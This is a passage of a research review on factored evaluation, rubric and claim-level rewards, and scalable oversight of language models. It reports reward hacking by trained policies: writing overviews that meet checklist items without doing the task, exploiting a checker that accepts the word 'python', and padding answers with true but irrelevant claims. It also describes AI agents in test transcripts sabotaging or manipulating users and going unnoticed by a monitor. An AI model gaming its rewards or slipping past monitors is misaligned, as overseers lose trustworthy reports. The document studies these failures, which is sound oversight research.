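Viswanathan and colleagues had the same problem as Chen and colleagues. In early experiments, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of the answer it should have given, which satisfied the checklist items without doing the task. They added an item to every checklist, with the maximum weight, for whether the answer addresses the request directly and suits its context. Unlike the other items, which cover parts of the answer, this one covers the whole answer.

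### Why overseer-only decomposition is competitive

Overseer-only decomposition does very well on Hubinger's question of whether people would want the finished system, because the trained policy runs without checkers. Shao and colleagues put the cost of a query to their agent at about $0.002 on one benchmark, compared with $1.80 for OpenAI's system.

Factored evaluation adds a lot of computation to training. Viswanathan and colleagues needed 92 hours on an eight-GPU machine to grade the answers and about 3 hours to train each model. Using three scores per item instead of 25 cut the grading to 32 hours, with similar results on two of three benchmarks and less consistent results on the third. Different answers to one medical question contain many of the same claims, so the *Baichuan-M3* team saved verdicts and reused them. This removed about 85% of the searches, but claims about slightly different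 doses were sometimes treated as the same.

Developers evidently accept the cost of these rewards to get better products. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) combines rubric scores with a check on each claim's citations. *Thomson* (2026) extracts the claims from a research report once, uses them for several rewards, and also checks them against each other. In customer support, *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) rewards an agent for covering the claims in a human operator's reply that the agent's own sources can verify. Leike and colleagues had hoped for oversight that developers would have no commercial reason to avoid, and these rewards appear to provide it at depth 1. A deeper tree would cost more, and none of these runs shows how much.

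### Which properties the runs exercise

These runs test isolated checks better than they test the other four properties that the theory relies on. The claim-level rewards test isolation more strictly than the rubrics and checklists, whose checkers read the whole answer.

These rewards don't use recursion. Even the medical checker, which may search several times before it rules on a claim, doesn't split the claim further. The rewards also use a fixed formula instead of a root judgement.

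The checkers are mostly stronger than the policy. In one case a 70B checker with web search judged an 8B policy, and in another a 72B checker judged a 7B policy, which Viswanathan and colleagues list as a limitation. Shao and colleagues tried a checker closer in strength to the policy by having Qwen3-8B, the model their policy started from, write and judge the rubrics. After 1,000 steps the policy had gained 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 under GPT models. Even then, the rubric writer could compare several answers, which the policy could not do while writing one.

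No run uses the improved policy as a checker. *Baichuan-M3* and *DR Tulu* come closest to an overseer that grows stronger with the policy's help. Both revise their rubrics in response to the policy's latest answers, and in the main *DR Tulu* run the rubric writer also read what the policy had found in its searches. The evidence therefore supports the favourable reading well for a well-equipped overseer making one level of easy checks, but these runs don't test the features that were supposed to let oversight keep up with a stronger system.

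### Would any accurate reward have done the same?

Factored evaluation is a way to get accurate verdicts where an undivided judgement would be poor. It doesn't require a score made of parts to have any special effect on learning. A sceptic can accept all these results and still give decomposition no credit for them, on the grounds that the policy learns from a number, so a holistic judge that produced equally accurate numbers should train an equally good policy. In one sense this is true, and it is consistent with the theory.

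*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, argues for such an effect because rubrics preserve feedback on each dimension, which a single score would lose. But Chen, Viswanathan and their colleagues all combined the verdicts into one score before updating the policy, so their gains can't have come from preserving that feedback.

The useful comparison is with the same judge grading without a checklist, which the table of checklist results includes. Rewards from the 72B judge alone made the policy worse on all five benchmarks. In one example, the judge without the checklist gave 100 to both a correct Spanish translation of a greeting and a jumble of several languages. With the checklist, it gave them 95.2 and 0.

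The checklist version had other advantages, but they don't seem to explain the whole result. Without the programs, it still scored 73.8 on FollowBench, against 70.3 for the judge with no checklist. The content of the checklists also mattered. When the 72B model wrote them from the instruction alone, the InFoBench score stayed at 84.3, but the IFEval score fell slightly below the starting model's.

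*ARES* (2026) reports a similar comparison, using GRPO and the same training data throughout. Policies averaged 49.53 after training with a holistic judge, 51.79 with a general rubric and 52.69 with rubrics written for each question. The general rubric achieved most of the gain despite containing nothing about the particular question, so most of the gain probably came from having explicit criteria.

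A more accurate judge can also train a worse policy. Skywork clearly beat the checklist scores on RewardBench, which tests how often a judge picks the better of two answers, but it trained worse policies on three of the five benchmarks. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of checker errors and found that the kind of error matters more than the number. Random errors mostly slow learning, but an error that the policy can learn to trigger may ruin it. In one experiment they describe, a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. Separate checks may leave the policy fewer errors to exploit, but the checklist results don't show whether that is why the checklists helped.

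The matching control is missing for factual accuracy. Chen and colleagues argue that language models can't reliably judge the factuality of a long answer as a whole, but they did not train a policy using the 70B model's judgments of whole answers, made with the same search results. Rewards that don't score individual claims can also reduce false statements. *Features as Rewards* (2026) reports 10% fewer hallucinations with a reward based on a model's internal activations, and in *Only Say What You Know* an all-or-nothing reward did about as well as the claim-level one on Llama-3.1-8B.

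## The case that decomposition is not what does the work

In most of these training runs, the checker sees material that the policy doesn't, such as search results or criteria based on a good answer. The gains may come from this material, and splitting the judgement may add little. If so, a single judge that saw the same material and graded each answer as a whole would train an equally good policy.

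If decomposition is not what produces the gains, the training results give factored evaluation little support. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) come closest to saying this themselves in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. They dropped claim-by-claim checking from a factuality reward and credit their results partly to judging each answer as a whole.

"Decomposition" here can mean itemising or isolating. Itemising gives a judge a list of points to check, which can help even a judge that reads everything. Isolating, which factored evaluation requires, makes the judge assess each point in a separate call.

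### One verdict on the whole answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues call their reward Binary RAR, for retrieval-augmented reward. Before training, they ran a web search for each prompt and stored up to ten pages. During training, a keyword search selects the eight stored passages most relevant to the policy's answer, each about 400 words long. Qwen3-32B takes the prompt, the whole answer and the passages as input in one pass. The reward is 0 if anything in the answer contradicts the passages and 1 otherwise, so a claim that the passages don't mention does not lower the reward.

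For comparison, they trained the same policy with a VeriScore reward. Qwen3-32B again did the checking, but it judged each claim separately against four shorter passages. For an answer with 30 claims, it could use up to 120 passages, so it was not short of evidence. In a third run, a general judge rated the overall quality of each answer from 0 to 10.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. The hallucination rate is the share of an answer's claims that a later check found unsupported, and AlpacaEval is a win rate on everyday requests.

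| Reward | Hallucination, biographies (%) | Hallucination, WildHallucination (%) | Average (%) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 76.2 | 47.6 | 61.9 | 54.7 |
| General quality judge | 80.4 | 50.3 | 65.4 | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 51.7 | 29.5 | 40.6 | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 45.8 | 29.2 | 37.5 | 53.9 |

Averaged over both benchmarks, long-form hallucination falls from 61.9 to 37.5. The paper's introduction gives the figures for biographies alone, a fall from 76.2 to 45.8. Binary RAR's lead over VeriScore also comes almost entirely from the biographies. The two are level on WildHallucination, which covers a wider range of subjects. The average gap was larger on the smaller Qwen3-4B, where Binary RAR scored 37.7 and VeriScore 46.9.

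The difference on AlpacaEval is much bigger. The 8B policy's score fell 1.4% from its starting value with Binary RAR and 22.8% with VeriScore. The 4B model's score fell about 8% with VeriScore and rose slightly with Binary RAR.

These numbers fit the deflationary reading well. When the checks were no longer isolated, the policy was at least as accurate, and the reward was two to four times faster to compute. Hallucination got worse when the general judge replaced fact-checking, but that judge was also given a different question, so the third run doesn't isolate the effect of evidence.

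### What else differed

VeriScore gives a graded score and Binary RAR is all-or-nothing, so the main comparison changes both the decomposition and the type of score. Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried several variants, which cover most of the other combinations.

| | Graded score | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Each claim judged separately | VeriScore; share of claims not contradicted | Not tried |
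| Whole answer judged at once | Factuality rating from 0 to 10 | Binary RAR |

The 0-to-10 rating used the same verifier and the same kind of evidence as Binary RAR, and it also judged the whole answer rather than isolated claims. It still worked less well, because the policy learned to write in styles the verifier favoured, so judging the whole answer is not enough to explain Binary RAR's success. Rewarding the share of uncontradicted claims also worked less well than Binary RAR, because the policy could raise that share with true but less relevant statements.

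The missing variant would check each claim separately and fail the answer if any claim was contradicted. The closest variant they tried was a VeriScore reward cut off at 0.5, but an answer can pass with almost half its claims unsupported. In *Only Say What You Know*, the all-or-nothing and claim-level rewards produced similar results, which gives some reason to think the difference would be small.

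The VeriScore baseline may also have been weaker than necessary. Chen, Asai and colleagues describe how it extracts and verifies claims but don't mention a relevance term, which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had needed to keep their policy's answers on topic. The large loss on AlpacaEval looks like the same failure. It also appeared early. The VeriScore run had to stop after 1,000 steps to protect the policy's other abilities, while the Binary RAR runs typically lasted 2,000.

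Binary RAR has no relevance term either, but it doesn't reward extra true claims. On biographies, its policy cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. A separate penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps the policy from cutting further. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set this penalty too low, the policy gave very short answers with almost no information and still received the reward.

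Binary RAR also involves itemising, because its verifier is instructed to examine each factual claim in the answer and compare it with the search results. The verifier may well work through the answer claim by claim within a single call. To measure hallucination after training, Chen, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4.1 split the answers into claims and a smaller model check each one.

### How false alarms add up

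The missing variant has a statistical problem that a single verdict avoids. Suppose an answer makes n claims, all true, and the checker wrongly rejects each one with probability p. If these mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one claim fails is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, and an answer gets no reward if any of its claims is rejected. A perfect answer with 30 claims would then have a 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, chance of getting no reward. To bring that down to 10%, the checker could wrongly reject only about one true claim in 285.

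The rule also favours short answers. A perfect answer with ten claims passes 60% of the time, compared with 21% for one with thirty, so a policy could almost triple its chance of a reward by leaving out two thirds of its claims.

A graded reward has no such bias, because a perfect answer scores 0.95 on average at any length. But a single mistake barely changes it. If one of the thirty claims is false and the checker always catches it, the average score falls to 0.92. False alarms alone make a perfect answer's score vary by about 0.04 either way, which is more than the penalty for the mistake.

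The 79% assumes that errors are independent, which makes it too high for most real checkers. If the search results lack one useful page, a checker may wrongly reject several claims about the same event, so the false alarms are concentrated in fewer answers. A judge of whole answers also makes mistakes, probably more on long answers, but it gives only one verdict per answer, so its false alarms don't compound across claims.

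An overseer could keep the separate checks and recheck every rejected claim. If the second check were independent of the first, the false-alarm rate per claim would fall to 0.25%, and only 7% of perfect thirty-claim answers would fail. But rechecking against the same search results would probably repeat the same mistakes, so the second check needs new evidence or a different checker. Binary RAR's advantage may therefore come partly from how verdicts are combined, which is a weaker objection to factored evaluation than evidence that isolated checks are poor.

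### Rubrics with and without separate verdicts

Gunjal and colleagues ran a more direct comparison for rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested two rubric methods against two other ways of scoring. In the rubric methods, the judge either gave a verdict on each item or read the whole list and gave one score. In the other two, the judge gave a plain score from 1 to 10 or a score after reading a reference answer.

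Policies trained with the judge that read the whole rubric did best overall, with relative gains over those trained on the plain score of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Training on separately judged items also improved on the starting model, but did no better than training on the plain score. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of judging items separately, because those verdicts were summed with hand-set weights (1.0 for an essential item and 0.3 for an optional one, for example), while the whole-rubric judge had no fixed weights to follow. Gunjal and colleagues describe such fixed sums as potentially brittle.

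In another experiment, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. Every judge in this table gave one score for the whole answer.

| What the judge saw besides the question and answer | Policy's HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8 |
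| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |

The best rubric added 12 points, and showing the judge a reference answer added almost 8. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric variant clearly beat the reference answer, but the difference is 0.3 points. Much of a rubric's value could therefore come from the good answer it is based on.

That explanation doesn't cover the rubrics that models wrote without a reference. In a closely related test, a rubric from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters led to a score of 31.9, about as good as the 32.4 from o3-mini's rubrics. The small Qwen model is unlikely to have supplied medical knowledge that GPT-4o-mini lacked. More likely, the judge did better because it had explicit points to look for. HealthBench grades answers with rubrics, which may exaggerate the benefit, but that can't explain the gain on multiple-choice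 questions.

Dividing quality into explicit points does seem to help, so the deflationary reading is too strong if it means that only outside information matters. But these results give no sign that the judge has to assess the points separately.

### What a rubric does for a small judge

Factored evaluation should matter most when the judge is weak. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies with judges of different sizes, with and without a rubric.

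| Judge | Policy's score with rubric (%) | Policy's score without (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9 | 25.3 | 2.6 |
| Qwen, 32B | 26.2 | 25.4 | 0.8 |
| Qwen, 14B | 25.0 | 24.9 | 0.1 |
| Qwen, 7B | 26.7 | 22.0 | 4.7 |

The smallest judge gained the most, and with a rubric it trained a better policy than either of the larger Qwen judges. But the 14B judge gained almost nothing, so the table doesn't show a steady trend. The trend is clearer in a separate test of the judges, in which Gunjal and colleagues took about 3,000 answers that clinicians had approved, had a model make a worse version of each, and counted how often a judge scored the original higher. Rubrics helped judges of every size, but they helped the small ones most.

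In both tests the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score. The result is good evidence that a list of criteria helps a weak judge, but it doesn't show whether checking each criterion separately would help more. The rubrics also came from stronger models that had seen reference answers, so the small judge relied partly on their ability.

### Judging the items together or apart

Many systems ask for a verdict on every item but put all the items in a single call, so the items are not isolated from each other. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian university entrance exams, grades answers this way, and so do Mahmoud and colleagues in their training runs. Others isolate the items by making a separate call for each one, as in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026). *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes separate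 calls as the default.

Judging rubric items together rather than separately changes many verdicts. The interference study had the same models judge HealthBench items both ways. With Qwen3-32B, 89% of the individual verdicts matched, but the full set of verdicts matched for only 36% of answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, the full set matched for 8%. Just reordering the items could flip a verdict. Random variation can't explain the differences, because repeated runs of the same request agreed at least 98% of the time.

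It is much less clear that the isolated verdicts are better. The study also measured how often each model agreed with GPT-4.1:

| Judge | Agreement when items are separate (%) | Agreement when items are together (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0 | 81.5 |

The two small judges agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when given all the items together, even though they ought to benefit most from judging each item separately. The paper suggests this may be because related items sometimes give a judge useful context. However, agreement with a stronger model is only a proxy for accuracy.

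Studies that use human labels support the same conclusion. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether cheap classifiers could replace language-model judges on about 5,000 pairs of an answer and a criterion. Their conclusions were the same whether the language models judged one criterion at a time or read the whole rubric. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five grading methods at the research organisation RAND, using expert grades on essays, biology tasks and attempts to get harmful output from models. Putting a single rubric in one prompt reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with their baseline graders. Splitting the criteria was consistently worse than the simpler methods. A list of items had no consistent advantage, though it may help small models or tasks with many criteria.

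The RAND study is the strongest evidence against isolating, because it compares the methods against experts. But it tested grading rather than training, and a more accurate judge doesn't always train a better policy.

Results from fact-checking research are more mixed. *MiniCheck* (2024) tested whether it helps to split a claim into two to four smaller facts before comparing it with a document. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed, specialised checkers improved in some cases and got worse in others, and the cost was two to four times as high. *QuanTemp* (2024), however, found that breaking numerical claims into questions improved checking, especially for claims with conflicting evidence, which often take several steps of reasoning to verify.

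*Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to reconcile these findings. They found that hand-written methods often split claims into pieces of the wrong size for the checker. Training the splitter on the checker's feedback raised accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points over existing methods. Splitting a claim that the checker can already handle only adds work and chances for error. Factored evaluation calls for splitting only where a question is too hard to judge directly, so a null result on easy claims is weak evidence against it.

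### Better lists and better sums

Research from 2026 shows how much depends on which items a rubric contains. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o pick the better of two answers to hard questions from the JudgeBench benchmark. Whenever it had a rubric, GPT-4o judged each item separately.

| Rubric | Accuracy (%) |
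|---|---|
| None | 55.6 |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9 |
| Written after reading sample answers | 66.8 |
| Refined, with equal weights | 70.0 |
| Refined, with weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3 |

A careless rubric was worse than no rubric at all, so separate verdicts clearly don't guarantee a better judgement.

The refinement method is called recursive rubric decomposition, or RRD. A model reads eight sample answers and proposes criteria. If more than two of the samples meet a criterion, it is too broad to tell good answers apart, and the model splits it into narrower ones. The method discards criteria that overlap with others or that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's. It stops after 15 rejected proposals, by which point the average rubric has grown from about 7 items to 20. The method then adjusts the weights so that criteria measuring much the same thing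 don't dominate the score.

Some of the improvement comes from outside information, since half of the sample answers came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, another leading model. When GPT-4o saw only its own samples, the refined rubric reached 62.3% instead of 73.3%. The gain over using no rubric fell from 17.7 points to 6.7, or to 1.8 with equal weights. The deflationary reading therefore explains more than half of this result, but not all of it.

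The gains carried over to training. Shen and colleagues used the refined rubrics to train Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the resulting policies had the best overall scores on a general benchmark and on HealthBench's hardest questions. The alternatives included other rubrics and a judge with no rubric, but not a judge that reads the refined rubric and grades the answer as a whole. The gains could therefore come from the refined criteria rather than from judging each criterion separately.

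Judging items separately can also work badly because of how the verdicts are combined. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept the rubric, the judge and its score for each item fixed, and changed only the formula for combining the scores. Each score reflects how confident the judge is that the answer meets the criterion. Equal weights don't give the items equal influence, because meeting some criteria raises the judge's score more than meeting others. If meeting a clear-cut criterion raises the score by 20 and meeting a vague one raises it by 2, an answer that meets only the clear-cut criterion will beat one that meets only five vague ones.

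To address this, Fan and colleagues limit extreme scores, using a range estimated from the answers under comparison. In their tests with Mistral-7B as the judge on one dataset, adding up the raw scores ordered all the answers correctly in 75.3% of groups, and adding up the limited scores did so in 77.2%. Turning each score into a yes or no before adding them up did so in only 31.4%, largely because it produced many ties.

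The differences were larger in training. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with Qwen3.6-27B as the judge. The starting model scored 43.3 on WritingBench. Training with the raw sum raised this to 45.8, and training with the limited scores raised it to 52.2. Both used identical verdicts on identical items, so the formula alone accounts for the difference.

Fan and colleagues' ranking tests weaken the case against judging rubric items separately that rests on Gunjal and colleagues' comparison. Yes-or-no verdicts did worst in those tests, and Gunjal and colleagues scored their separately judged items with a weighted sum of yes-or-no verdicts. A better formula might have closed the gap with the judge that read the whole rubric.

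## The case that one level of decomposition is too shallow a test

Comparing separate checks with a single verdict on the whole answer may be a weak test of factored cognition. Nobody seriously doubted that a capable model with a search engine can check who founded NVIDIA. The dispute is about parts that are too hard to judge directly, so that someone has to split them again and decide what all the verdicts together imply. A claim-level reward splits the answer only once and combines the verdicts with a fixed formula, so it could succeed or fail without showing much about whether that harder process works. This argument is an inference from what Ought and others hoped to find out, and the developers of these rewards don't make it themselves.

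In a logical version of the theory, explaining a statement s means giving simpler statements, s₁ to sₙ, and the further statement that together they imply s. Any of these that is still too hard to judge is explained in the same way. The optimistic hypothesis is that every correct answer has a tree of such explanations in which a person can check every leaf. A reward like VeriScore checks s₁ to sₙ but not the statement that they imply s. The hypothesis also covers only whether a good tree exists, and in amplification the people or models doing the small tasks have to find it.

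### Ought's claim trees

Ought tried to measure the effect of depth directly in its 2020 experiment with film reviews. An expert considered each root claim at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. Ought built 51 trees around such claims and analysed the 49 in which at least four people had judged every step. Of these, 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones.

The participants gave 2,722 judgements of how likely a single step was to be valid. One invalid step was enough for the root claim to fail.

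Each tree came in three versions. In Ought's numbering, depth 0 is the root claim alone, depth 1 adds quotations for and against it, and depth 2 puts subclaims between the claim and the quotations.

Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, so Ought ranked the judgements for each step and passed the step if the judgement at a chosen percentile was above a chosen threshold. It picked the percentile and threshold after seeing the data, separately for each depth, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 80%.

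| Depth (Ought's numbering) | Percentile | Threshold (%) | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 59 | 2 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30 | 69 | 9 | 2 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1 | 23 | 10 | 1 | 0.69 |

Rejecting every claim would have scored about 0.51. Verdicts were correct for 33 of the 51 trees at depth 1 and for 34 of the 49 trees with depth-2 figures. Ought writes that its results don't show whether the two depths differ significantly.

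The depth-2 result also depends heavily on the settings. The 1st percentile is close to the lowest judgement, so one very sceptical judge could cause a tree to be rejected. With the median judgement and a threshold of 75%, accuracy was 0.55.

Still, the judges, who had never read the review, could sometimes tell where a bad argument about it broke down. At the 25th percentile, nine of the false trees had a step rated below 25%, compared with one of the true trees.

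Ought then examined nine false claims that had passed at a simpler setting, where accuracy was about 0.59. In eight of them, the judges had not noticed that key evidence was missing, as with the film banned in China. The opposing expert could answer only with quotations, which cannot show that a review lacks something. Complex individual steps also contributed to eight of the nine errors.

One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called them "rich kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. A reader of the whole review could tell from clues such as one of them being a college graduate. But such clues can be scattered over 5,000 characters, and Ought found it hard to fit them into a 200-character quotation. In cases like this, the claim is more than 60% likely given the quotations alone, but less than 10% likely given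 the full text.

At the same setting, Ought rejected 12 true claims. For six of them, the evidence was indirect or ambiguous. One reviewer conveyed approval through a long account of the heroine's bad luck, and no single sentence in it amounts to praise.

Ought thought larger trees would reduce both kinds of error, and hoped trees of depth 5 would one day handle claims about whole collections of books. Commenting on Owain Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), Wei Dai wrote that the results didn't seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the further experiments, since he could find no later update. The experiment shows people failing at the step from parts to whole, which claim-level rewards leave out, but it gives little reason to think more depth would have helped.

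### True claims that add up to a falsehood

A flat score can be wrong even when every verdict in it is right. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built the MontageLie benchmark from stories that tell only real events, but in the wrong order. They started with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini listed the events in each summary, a program shuffled the list, and the model then wrote a new summary in which each event seemed to follow the one before.

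In their example, Mike's violence comes before his break-up with Amy and her outing with John. If the outing comes first, Amy seems to have provoked the violence.

The table shows how well three methods, all using GPT-4o-mini, told true summaries from rearranged ones. The scores are AUC values, the percent chance that a method rates the true summary higher, so guessing scores 50.

| Method | Heavy shuffling | Very light shuffling | Average over four levels |
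|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| One judgement of the whole summary | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| DoveScore | 69.1 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

FActScore did no better than guessing, because it checks each fact separately and the facts are all true. DoveScore, which Zheng and colleagues designed, also splits the summary, but it compares the order of the events with their order in the source:

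score = α · E · O + (1 − α) · D

E is the share of events that the source supports, and D is the share of other facts that it supports. α is the share of facts that are events. O is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order.

This one extra check raised the decomposed method's performance from chance to slightly above the holistic judge's. That supports factored evaluation, since it suggests that FActScore failed because it ignored how the facts were related, not because it split the text.

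But O measures only how much of the order is wrong, regardless of how much the error matters. Ten events form 45 pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events lowers O by only about 2%, even if the swap shifts the blame from Mike to Amy. A stronger model would probably judge the whole summary better, but it couldn't fix FActScore, whose verdicts on the separate facts may already be correct.

Models also write misleading combinations without being asked. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, had models use Wikipedia passages to write biographies for names that several people share. Llama-13b-chat wrote about a Dick Hanley who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to an American football figure. FActScore gave the biography 100%, because Wikipedia supports each fact separately.

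Chiang and Lee's corrected measure, D-FActScore, groups the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person, then checks each group against a single person's page. Human annotators applied both measures to 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore (%) | D-FActScore (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 |

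Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee found that Llama was good at copying sentences from its sources, while Tulu was better at distinguishing the people they described. A reward based on FActScore would therefore have wrongly favoured copying over telling people apart. An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the models correctly but gave smaller gaps between the two scores, with Llama falling only from 95.3 to 86.4.

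This is close to a test for contradictions, because facts about two people often conflict when applied to one person. A general test would have to compare claims with each other. An answer with 30 claims has 435 pairs, so comparing every pair takes more than 14 times as many checks as judging each claim once, and some conflicts involve three or more claims. *Thomson* is unusual among these training methods because it checks claims against each other at all.

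Even that would miss a false connection between compatible facts, as in Chiang and Lee's example that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain.

When something is omitted, there is no second claim to compare. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) studies news previews that readers can't interpret properly unless they know, for example, why an event happened. A rubric can catch an omission if its author thought of it in advance. But Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges who don't use the rubric can rate rubric-trained models worse, so a model may satisfy the rubric without writing better answers.

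*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, explains why this is hard to fix with logic. A claim can follow from the evidence and still mislead, because readers infer more than it strictly states. None of the work the survey covers gives a criterion for when splitting a claim into atomic facts preserves its truth. The problem is smaller in arithmetic, where the parts determine the whole. One system that passed financial claims to an automated solver accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92.

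A judge at the root also has to use the leaf verdicts. In *MisleadQA* (2026), models given true statements that did not apply to the question often chose the wrong answer those statements suggested, even when they had separately judged the statements to be out of scope.

### Combining evidence that shares its errors

Judging the whole from its parts gets harder when the stakes rise. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) consider how developers might use research by AI agents to decide whether the next system is safe. They argue that the overall assessment could be badly wrong even if every piece of research is correct and states its uncertainty properly, because the pieces may share assumptions and methods, and the agents that produce them may share weights and training data.

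Suppose that each of five tests misses a dangerous system 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, all five tests miss it once in 100,000 cases. But if the tests share a flaw, they might all miss it together in 2% of cases, while each still misses it 10% of the time overall. That joint failure is 2,000 times as likely as with independent misses, even though each test, assessed on its own, is just as reliable.

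Bowkis and colleagues warn that recursive reward modelling and similar proposals may not work here because they lack a good way to combine correlated evidence. Adding more levels of decomposition wouldn't solve this by itself, since someone would have to combine correlated verdicts at every level.

### When splitting loses the question

In Ought's experiment, an expert who knew the answer built each tree. A working overseer would need a model to split the questions, and Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. GPT-5-mini broke each question into an average of nine subtasks and answered them. It passed a subtask to a person if its confidence was below 0.8, which happened for a fifth of them. It then combined all the answers into a final one.

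Xu and colleagues tried this on the questions where the model was least confident. The table compares the final answers with those of people working without help. The questions in the last three datasets are about whether an AI assistant in a transcript is behaving suspiciously.

| Dataset | People unaided (%) | With delegated subtasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (factual questions) | 45 | 55 |
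| QuALITY (long stories) | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0 | 18 |
| BIG-Bench (mostly reasoning puzzles) | 28 | 26 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 50 | 8 |
| Hidden Agenda (manipulation) | 57 | 0 |
| SHADE-Arena (sabotage) | 17 | 0 |
| Web of Lies (false claims) | 100 | 0 |

The gain on Humanity's Last Exam comes from two correct answers, and each deception dataset contributed at most ten items. With samples this small, the reasons for the failures are more informative than the percentages.

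Delegation worked best on FACTS Search, where a question often combines several facts that people can look up separately. The model scored 55% with delegation and 30% alone. The gain on QuALITY is weaker evidence for human oversight, because the model passed almost no subtasks to people and only matched its score without them.

On the deception items, GPT-5-mini broke the content of the conversation into subtasks but left out the question about it. In one transcript, an AI tutor tries to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model produced ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moves money to an unauthorised account. The model produced 14 subtasks on topics such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks and answered them all confidently, but it included no subtask on whether the agent was acting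 suspiciously.

A claim-level reward would probably miss the same thing. If the tutor's gardening advice were accurate, its claims would pass, and the attempt to get the user to click a link might not contain a factual claim.

In some logic puzzles, the model instead made no subtask for the hardest step, which was finding a solution that satisfied every person's statement. It translated each statement into formal logic with complete confidence but left the solving to the final step, where nobody checked it.

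Deeper trees would not have prevented these failures, because splitting a question about keeping cats away only produces smaller questions about cats. Someone had to check the split itself. Leike and colleagues had proposed a similar check, in which a separate agent looks for omissions.

Shi and colleagues redesigned the method to keep the original question in view. Their model states the overall objective, explains why each subtask is relevant, and can split unresolved subtasks again, which in principle provides the recursion that claim-level rewards lack. Yet the raters corrected fewer of the model's errors with this help than without it. On unsafe plans from one benchmark of AI agents, their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 84.9%, although it rose on safe plans.

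The recursion may have had little chance to affect the results. On another dataset, 86.5% of sessions had no unanswered subtasks, which left little to split again.

### Deeper trees and flat rewards

Some rubrics do have several layers. PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which AI agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers, divides each paper into nested requirements. A judge grades the smallest requirements, and the score at each higher level is a weighted average of the scores below it. It is unclear whether anyone has trained a policy on these rubrics.

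Even if someone did, the layers would add less depth than they seem to. With fixed weighted averages, the weight of a leaf in the final score is just the product of the weights on the way down to it:

leaf's weight = w₁ · w₂ · … · w_d

Suppose a section counts for half of the total score, an experiment for 40% of that section, and one requirement for 20% of that experiment. The requirement is then worth 4% of the total. A flat list that weights each requirement by its share of the total gives every answer the same score as the tree does. The layers may help people write a complete list and choose sensible weights, but they add no judgements. A tree would go beyond a flat rubric only if the score at an upper level depended on more than a fixed average of the scores below it, for example if a judge decided what the lower verdicts jointly imply.

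Some training methods start with a structured rubric and then flatten it. *DEEPRUBRIC* takes its criteria from a tree of evidence, but a judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4, and the rubric reward is the weighted mean of those scores. This makes up half of the total reward, with the rest coming from formatting, citations and the use of search. Shen and colleagues' recursive refinement also splits broad criteria but ends with a single list.

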